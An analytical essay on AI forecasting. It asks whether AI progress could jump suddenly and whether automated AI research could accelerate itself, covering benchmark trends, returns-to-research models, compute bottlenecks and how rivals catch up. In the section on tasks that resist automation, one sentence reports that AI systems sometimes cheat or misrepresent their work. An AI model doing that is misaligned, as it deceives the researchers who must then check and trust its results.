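The survey's only other AI trend was the error rate in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend. But the trend covered just two years, so it shows little about how surprising AlexNet was.

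### Is AGI like other technologies?

AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument that a large jump is more likely around AGI than in other technologies, where it called the base rate "extremely low", but it described the question as open. It published this conclusion in 2018 and last updated it in May 2020. By then the survey had found 20 robust jumps of more than ten years, but the text still mentions only about five verified ones, so "extremely low" now seems too strong.

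One of the arguments AI Impacts rejected is a version of the missing-ingredient argument, in which intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but few of them caused large jumps.

A better argument for jumps is that machines' skills are uneven. A driverless car has to handle every situation before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when driverless cars take over. AI Impacts answers that new machines usually help people before they replace them, which spreads out the gains. AI research has followed that pattern so far, since researchers already use AI systems to help with their work. But by the time AI can do the last research task that still needs a person, it may be much better than people at most of the others, and research could then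 speed up quickly.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives another base rate of 24%, from a rougher survey in which 12 of 50 technologies plausibly had a big jump at some point. One reader of the 2021 *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, part of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, accepted 24% for a whole field's history but put the chance for AI well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong. Another pointed out that the 24% covers a jump at any time, while a jump at AGI has to come at one particular point.

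Some examples on the list are also doubtful. The list includes the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips, as a possible big jump, but early MOSFETs were slow and unreliable, and the number of calculations a dollar could buy grew at about the same rate before and after their invention.

People who expect a sudden jump argue that past technologies are the wrong comparison. In their view, general intelligence differs in kind from what current neural networks do, as nuclear energy differs from fire. One reader imagined two physicists in 1870 arguing about whether explosives would ever improve suddenly. The first treats the sun as a larger version of familiar energy sources. The second knows that no fire or gravitational collapse could have kept the sun burning for as long as geologists say the Earth has existed, so an unknown and much stronger source must exist. In this analogy, the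 human brain corresponds to the sun.

The same reader saw the weakness in this analogy. The second physicist could prove that known sources of energy were too weak, but nobody has a similar proof about neural networks. Such a proof becomes harder to imagine each time larger or better-trained networks learn something that earlier ones could not.

How a technology develops may also affect how good its first version is. Another reader contrasted the atomic bomb, which physicists designed from theory, with the steam engine. Thomas Savery built a commercial steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out the theory of its efficiency until 1824. For most of the time between, engineers improved engines by trial and error. The reader exaggerated how close the first bombs came to the physical limit, since the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium. Still, AI development looks more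 like the steam engine's. Developers find out what works by experiment and often cannot explain why, so the first AGI is unlikely to be close to the best possible one.

The most sweeping objection comes from a commenter in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, who argues that people should learn nothing from history about something as unprecedented as AGI, because anyone can find a pattern to suit them by choosing the right technologies. This is a reasonable warning about relying on examples. But if the past is no guide, the atomic bomb and human evolution are not evidence for a jump either, and the argument for one has to depend on how AI works.

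The If Anyone Builds It piece *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes the same point as Alexander's IQ example. Straight-line trends often continue for another year or two, but forecasters usually don't know what level on the graph would change the world.

### Tests that leap

A steep rise on a graph of AI progress can be a jump, in which one model lands far above the trend and gives its developer a sudden lead. It can also be a change of slope, in which progress becomes faster and stays faster, so a constant lag in time means a larger capability gap. A test score can also rise steeply while ability improves steadily, because scores start near 0%, end near 100% and rise fastest in between. The steep middle of this S-shaped curve doesn't necessarily give anyone a new advantage.

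Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose extremely fast. The test puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

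These scores are broadly comparable because none relies on a harness that a developer designed for its own model. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Comparing 0.50% with 99.9% would therefore mean counting a change of harness as progress by the model.

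The comparable scores look less sudden as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Date in 2026 | Best score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% doesn't require a jump in ability. The odds rose about 86-fold in the first four months and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled each month in both periods. At that steady pace, a score goes from 1% to 99% in a little over eight months. Three scores from two developers can't prove that the pace was steady, and growth in the first period is slower if counted from Opus 4.6's own release in February.

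Researchers had a similar dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring caused much of this sharpness. Many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer has ten parts and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, the results look like this:

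| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and his colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, most of the sudden improvements became gradual. Both sides also compared models of different sizes, so even a real threshold in size would not have meant a sudden change from one month to the next.

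That dispute is now mostly of historical interest, but the arithmetic still applies to long tasks, where the user may need a perfect result. Suppose a research project takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 37% of its projects, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes fewer than 1%. Real systems can find and correct some of their mistakes, which would narrow the difference. Still, a small lead in reliability could determine which company can leave a whole project to its AI.

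### A change of slope

Measures that combine many tests have moved much more steadily. On Epoch AI's index, the best score was 161.7 in late April 2026. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported a score of 167 for that model. The best score therefore rose at a rate of about 15 points a year, while the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost nothing to 62.7% over the same period.

The index does show one earlier acceleration. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Progress has stayed close to the new rate since then.

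The first reasoning models also came close to causing a jump. The best score rose by 5.7 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 twelve weeks later. At eight points a year, that gain would have taken almost nine months, so o1 came about six months early by AI Impacts' formula. The scores have a margin of error of several points, so o1 could have come anywhere from close to zero to more than a year early. Six months would be tiny in AI Impacts' survey, but it is longer than the usual lag between AI developers.

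Because its units are arbitrary, Epoch's index is better evidence that no large jump has happened than that progress isn't accelerating. If Epoch stretched the upper part of the scale, the straight line since 2024 would curve upward. But a large break between two successive models would still be visible on any smoothly stretched scale.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in more natural units. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon doubled every 89 days on data since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the full series since 2019. Because the full series includes the faster recent years, the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer than 196 days.

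The recent rate is uncertain too. A METR correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In a year, a horizon grows 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, sevenfold if it doubles every 4.2 months, and less than fourfold if it doubles every 196 days.

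The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. Opus 4.6 was one to two months ahead of the 89-day trend, depending on how much METR's correction lowered the older figure, and five to seven months ahead of the 196-day trend.

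The rise in METR's horizon could still be the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, but the curve's midpoint can't have been as early as mid-2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. If that was just past the midpoint, the curve should level off at about seven hours, and Opus 4.6 passed that within six months. A later midpoint is possible, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and the data can't be used to locate the slowdown before it begins.

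METR's measurements become unreliable at the level of capability where a jump would matter most. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". If a model had suddenly become able to do a month's work, METR could not have used these tasks to distinguish it from one that had stayed on the trend.

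Jumps can also be hard to recognise because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. Fable 5 scored 60 points in June 2026, Fable 5.1 shared first place in September with 53, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. Fable 5.1 was better than Fable 5, so the fall came from revised tests. The rise from 53 to 65 could be due to unusually fast progress, another change in the tests or both. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to run Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the same version of the tests.

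## Would automated AI research accelerate itself?

AI progress could accelerate without a breakthrough if AI systems took over AI research and each improvement to them brought the next one sooner. The acceleration would last only if the systems' contribution grew faster than the research got harder. Shortages of computing power, people or time could still slow it.

### The feedback loop

Better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that this workforce could equal 20 million researchers. They divide the about 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI alone can generate in a day by 500,000, which they treat as one researcher's daily output. Models produced that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research tasks. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers,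 compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers. But even 1% of the central figure would be 200,000 researchers.

Many technologies help to improve themselves, as when better chips run better software for designing chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish this ordinary feedback loop, which AI has had for a long time, from what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A company whose AI research was fully automated could still slow down if new ideas became scarce quickly enough, although some writers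 assume that full automation must lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

### When research speeds up

Chan and colleagues model this contest with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

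growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. If better software makes a system cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more copies. If it makes training more efficient, the same chips can train a more capable system, which they count as extra researchers in the same proportion. They call this second assumption "potentially questionable". With E = kA, where k is a constant, the equation becomes

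growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Together these effects make growth 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

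This calculation could underestimate progress because it starts at today's pace, as if replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers brought no immediate gain. But it also leaves out every obstacle except the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so it could instead be an overestimate.

### Estimates of r

No company has fully automated its research, so researchers have to estimate r from the history of human research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software in each subfield had improved.

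Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models at the top. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two subfields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so they include futures in which fully automated research gradually slows down. The table shows how much these differences matter if β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months:

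| r | Each doubling takes | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 21% longer than the last | Never |
| 1.07 | 95% as long as the last | About 7 years |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 31 months |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 76% as long | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% as long | 9 months |
| 3.21 | 21% as long | 5 months |

Even if r for language models is certainly within its interval, progress could take five months or seven years to become ten times as fast.

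The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If r stays at 1.39, progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast when λ is 1, and 32 months when λ is 0.7.

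Growing computing power probably biases the estimates upward. Companies' computing power rose quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. Crediting such gains to researchers alone makes research look more productive than it would be in a software intelligence explosion, when the stock of chips would be roughly fixed.

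Other errors could push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most of the estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. Measuring research effort by papers on language also leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that contributed much to the "residual connections" used in language models. If Ho and Whitfill included all the relevant outside research, their measure of total effort would probably grow more slowly, and r would be higher.

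They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. If software improves at a constant rate, r is the growth of software divided by the growth of research inputs. Their figures give

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 is the yearly growth in the logarithm of software efficiency, which means that efficiency roughly triples each year. The 1.3 and 0.85 are the growth rates of computing power and staff, and the weights are their estimated shares in research. This r is just below the threshold. At this rate, efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months, but Chan and colleagues assume that it doubles every 4.5 months. Putting their rate into the same formula raises r to 1.6, which is above the threshold. Researchers therefore can't tell which side of the threshold AI is on until they agree how fast software is improving now.

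### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers but not the chips. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which extra researchers always help somewhat, but computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output. They base that share mainly on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, with adjustments. In this case r must be divided by three. That lowers the central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6 and the top of the interval for language models from 3.21 to 1.07, which removes almost all of the apparent evidence for an explosion.

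Whether that correction is too harsh or too mild depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

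In their first model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips was 2.58, which means that good researchers can largely make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

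Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in the second model. That model also explains research computing partly by training computing, from which they had calculated it, so its close fit to the data is weak evidence for the model.

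The elasticity matters enormously for what a company could do with more researchers. Suppose that it gained a thousand times as many and kept the same computing power. If both inputs have equal weight and λ is 1, research would speed up as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | With 1,000 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
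| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the limit of about 30-fold for the case in the third row. Whitfill and Wu show that, with an elasticity below 1, growth could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They consider this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too. But progress could still speed up tenfold in the third row's case, which would bring ten years of progress in one and widen a follower's gap accordingly. A shortage of computing power could therefore rule out an explosion in the mathematical sense while progress still became much faster.

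Companies can also save computing power by running small experiments and predicting how the results will change at a larger scale. Whitfill and Wu observe that a fixed advantage of this kind, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at such predictions as models grew. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the predictions, but they consider the evidence mixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that could help settle the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each one discovers.

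### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project can go at most 10 times as fast. At 95% the limit is 20 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. A company can move people from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but this doesn't raise the limit if the number of people stays the same.

The limit rises quickly if automation keeps advancing. Each time AI halves the remaining human work, the possible speed-up doubles. A company that did this every six months could keep accelerating for years without reaching full automation.

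Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the economists' underlying paper, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even though some tasks resist automation. Hardware improvements need factories that take years to build, which weakens this result as evidence for a sudden lead. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation longest.

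Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) observed that AI systems struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks. They have improved a great deal since, and the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. But Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. People then have to check the results, which adds more human work as the volume of AI research grows.

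Data could become another bottleneck. The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Developers can avoid this problem in mathematics and programming, where a system can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check whether they succeeded. AI research has some of the same advantage, since a system can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, an experiment may take months and produce ambiguous results. An AI that improved very quickly at AI research might therefore not improve as quickly at everything else.

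### Limits to working in parallel

Under Chan and colleagues' equation, a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. Ho and Whitfill point out that this is implausible. Infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and some discoveries have to come before others.

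A value of λ below 1 captures only part of this problem. Each added researcher speeds up progress by less than the last, but the total speedup has no limit. At λ = 0.5, for example, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast, and a million times as many make progress 1,000 times as fast.

The economist Philip Trammell proposed a different equation, in which the usefulness of more researchers depends on the quality of the existing software. Once there are very many researchers, adding more hardly helps until the software improves. This equation describes research that proceeds in steps more realistically. But it is also harder to estimate, as Ho and Whitfill note, so nobody knows how many automated researchers a company could use before adding more would hardly help.

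This uncertainty matters most at the start of full automation, when a company might go from a few thousand researchers to millions within weeks. The models were built to describe economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and economists haven't tested them on anything close to such a jump.

The number of researchers is also a poor measure of their ability. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would be of little use. Yet most models of an intelligence explosion describe AI systems that become more numerous rather than more intelligent. If a brilliant researcher can solve problems that no number of mediocre ones can, improvements in ability could speed up research more than the equation implies. But intelligence has plausibly improved much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. Ho and Whitfill leave open which effect is larger.

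### The time each round takes

Even with unlimited researchers, a company has to finish one AI system before that system can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

He starts from the usual kind of equation, in which the speed of improvement is proportional to A raised to some power. If the power is above 1, even if it is only 1.001, the curve has a vertical asymptote, which means that A reaches infinity at a definite date. The equation can be useful before that date even if A never really becomes infinite, but it suggests that any growth faster than exponential must head towards such a date.

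Ord shows that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. Suppose that A starts at 2 and squares itself every year, going to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Its percentage growth increases every year, but it has no vertical asymptote. Growth like this occurs when the speed of improvement is proportional to A × log(A). For example, there might be A researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows.

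This is a narrow exception in the usual equations, but it becomes the normal case once Ord accounts for AI systems arriving in steps. If each round takes at least some minimum time, a company can complete only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite, however large the steps become. The total could become infinite by that date only if the rounds shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit before it.

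A calculation published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 shows how automated AI research could accelerate itself. If AI researchers run on computers that they themselves make faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years. But if the doublings took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total would grow without limit, even though each was shorter than the last.

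Accounting for generation time noticeably changes the estimate of 17 months. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Suppose that every round takes exactly three months and the first improves software by 59%, which is the present pace if software doubles every 4.5 months. Suppose also that the percentage gain per round rises with software quality as in Chan and colleagues' equation. The eighth round, which starts after 21 months, then brings about ten times the percentage gain of the first, so progress becomes ten times as fast four months later than in the original calculation. The difference is larger near the end, where the original equation reaches infinity before the 19th month, while the stepwise version has improved software about 80-fold after 18 months.

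Companies may be able to shorten the rounds. They can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would reach a given level sooner. Some rounds are already very short, since an AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds. Ord doubts that such quick changes could improve the system much without changes to the model itself. He thinks every kind of round will eventually reach a minimum length.

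He considers it plausible that an explosion would then have several phases. Progress would first accelerate as machines replaced people and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and finally level off as the software approached some limit. A fixed lag might therefore lead to a growing capability gap only temporarily, although the gap would stay large throughout the fast exponential phase.

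Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β instead of λ ÷ β. The two are easy to confuse because both formulas give 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' numbers, but the results match only when β is almost exactly 1, as it is here, or when λ and β are almost equal. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, λ ÷ β would be 1.4 and Ord's r would be 1.2. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but an estimate of one is not comparable with an estimate of the other.

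His analysis also implies that measurements of r are limited evidence. An r above 1 over a few years is evidence that research could accelerate, but the returns may change at levels of capability no one has reached.

### What companies have measured

AI systems have very quickly taken over a large amount of work at frontier developers. At Anthropic, they wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Anthropic also has a broader measure, the share of research and development work that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures warrant caution. OpenAI and Google also report that nearly every part of their technical work involves AI, but these reports don't measure how much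 faster the work goes.

The 80% and the 26% measure different things. A researcher who decides what to build, has Claude write all the code and then checks the results may still do most of the work that takes judgement. The 26% is closer to the share of labour in the models, though not the same. AI also helps people with the other 74%.

Even so, the figure allows a rough estimate of the acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, effective labour would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. If labour accounts for one-third of research output, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, progress would be about 11% faster (1.35^(1/3) ≈ 1.11). On Epoch's index, the pace would rise from about 15 points a year to between 16 and 17.

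From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by about 16 points a year. That is consistent with an 11% acceleration, but it is also close enough to the old rate that there may have been no acceleration. Much of the research behind Astra must also have been done before the summer of 2026, and AI was leading less of the work then. A sustained doubling of the pace over that year would have raised the score by about 30 points, so the index rules that out.

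On the same assumptions, progress would double only if AI multiplied research labour eightfold, which means doing about 88% of the work. If AI's share rose towards that level without any visible effect on progress, the constraint would probably be computing power or something else.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that it did not yet have an AI system that could design and develop its own successor, and that reaching one was "not inevitable". Chan and colleagues also say that automation has not yet made research productive enough for an intelligence explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that newer systems are probably getting close. Chan's and Cunningham's papers are not fully independent of the other evidence, because Whitfill co-wrote Cunningham's paper, the estimates of r and the study of computing power, and Davidson co-wrote Chan's. A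 small group of people has produced most of the quantitative work on this question, largely from the same scarce data.

Some of them expect the explosion to be very fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave a probability of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Chan and colleagues' calculation comes close to this, because the last 12 of its 17 months contain nearly eight doublings, which would take almost three years at the present pace. However, the calculation doesn't include bottlenecks. If computing power reduces r as much as Ho and Whitfill's correction suggests, full automation could still speed up progress a lot at first, but progress would then slow down again.

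## Could rivals keep up with an accelerating leader?

An accelerating leader would pull away only if its rivals could neither copy its discoveries nor make the same ones soon afterwards. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind without imitation. So imitation seems to halve the lag while people still do much of the research. Whether it could do the same against a leader that has automated its research depends on how each method of imitation works.

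### Ways to catch up

Published research is the easiest source of ideas for a follower, whose own AI systems could read and test new papers as fast as they appeared. A leader can stop publishing, but when it announces a new kind of model, rivals still learn that the approach works.

Employees who change jobs can take a whole method to a rival, but their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose an engineer leaves the leader and her new employer needs three months to put what she knows into practice. Hiring and retraining people won't get much faster just because the leader does. In those three months, the leader's software will improve about 1.6-fold if its quality doubles every 4.5 months, but eightfold if it doubles every month.

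Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could speed up as the leader does. A stronger model produces better examples, and followers can start collecting them on the day of release. ChinaTalk mentions a related shortcut, in which followers train on the same practice tasks and specialised datasets as the leader but pay less for them. But distillation requires access to the leader's model, so it stops working if the leader keeps its best systems private.

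A follower that stole the leader's model weights, the numbers that training produces, would catch up at once. If the stolen model could do AI research, the follower could also use it to speed up its own progress from the same point. The follower would still need enough chips to run the model, and it would miss every later improvement unless it stole again. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei giving better protection for Anthropic's weights as one of the two main reasons for delaying the company's next model.

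Independent rediscovery doesn't require anything from the leader. It would also speed up as the follower automated its own research, though the follower would reach each stage later than the leader. If the leader closed every other route, its rivals would have to rely on rediscovery.

### DeepSeek and reasoning models

DeepSeek's reproduction of reasoning models shows how several of these routes can work together. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released R1 with open weights and a paper explaining the method.

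DeepSeek's account of R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes a fairly simple training method. The researchers gave one of the company's existing language models maths and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers without showing the model any worked solutions. Its score on a difficult American maths contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it began to check its own work. The researchers then added some written examples and further training to make the final model easier to use.

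Much of this was DeepSeek's own work. It had published the learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that it had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models. I think DeepSeek caught up mostly by rediscovering the method, and that knowing OpenAI had already succeeded helped a lot.

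The 130 days are counted from when OpenAI announced its method, which it had found earlier. In November 2023, news reports described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school-level maths problems, and later reports treated it as a forerunner of o1. Counted from November 2023, DeepSeek was about 14 months behind. OpenAI had also announced o3, a considerably stronger model, a month before R1 appeared.

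R1 is good evidence that a single idea doesn't stay exclusive for long once people can see it working. An accelerating leader would produce a series of such ideas, and a follower that needed 130 days for each would have to work on many at once to keep up.

### Catching up gets cheaper

A follower can reach an old level of capability with much less computing power than the leader needed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to measure how quickly this saving grows. It calls the saving "catch-up algorithmic progress". The usual estimate had been about threefold a year. That figure came from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining, the initial stage of training.

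The analysis used models from 2023 to 2025 and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, it identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell.

The overall estimate depends on how one combines the levels. Under an average with weights chosen by the author, the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. At the median level it falls 16-fold, halving every 2.9 months. Taking other research into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold was too low.

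These rates can be turned into a delay for a follower with fewer chips. Suppose it starts with methods as good as the leader's, benefits from every later improvement in efficiency, and waits until it can afford the same result:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with half the leader's compute | Delay with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
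| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9.2 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |
| 200-fold | 1.6 months | 5.2 months |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is only about nine months behind at a rate of 20-fold a year, compared with more than two years at the old estimate of threefold. The higher rate makes the recent record of Chinese companies easier to explain.

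The new estimates may be too high, though. Test questions leak into training data over time, and developers tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more computing power when they answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out. And when a company distils a stronger model, the calculation leaves out the compute used to train that stronger model. The estimates therefore partly measure how well companies can imitate a leader that sells access to its models. If the leader stopped selling access, the compute needed to catch up would probably fall more slowly.

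### Unequal computing power

Once AI systems do the research, a developer with fewer chips also has fewer researchers. Suppose two developers automate research on the same day with equally good software, but one has half as many chips, and neither learns from the other. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, with their λ of 1.40, the smaller developer's research starts out 38% as fast. By the time the larger developer's software quality has doubled nine times, the smaller one has completed about one and a half doublings, and the larger one's software is about 170 times better.

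With a more realistic λ of 0.7 and the same returns to research effort, the smaller developer starts out 62% as fast as the larger one. The larger one needs 25 months for nine doublings, and the smaller one completes a little over four in that time, which leaves a gap of about 28-fold. That is still very large for two companies that started level. By comparison, at a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, having half the compute would have put the smaller one less than three months behind.

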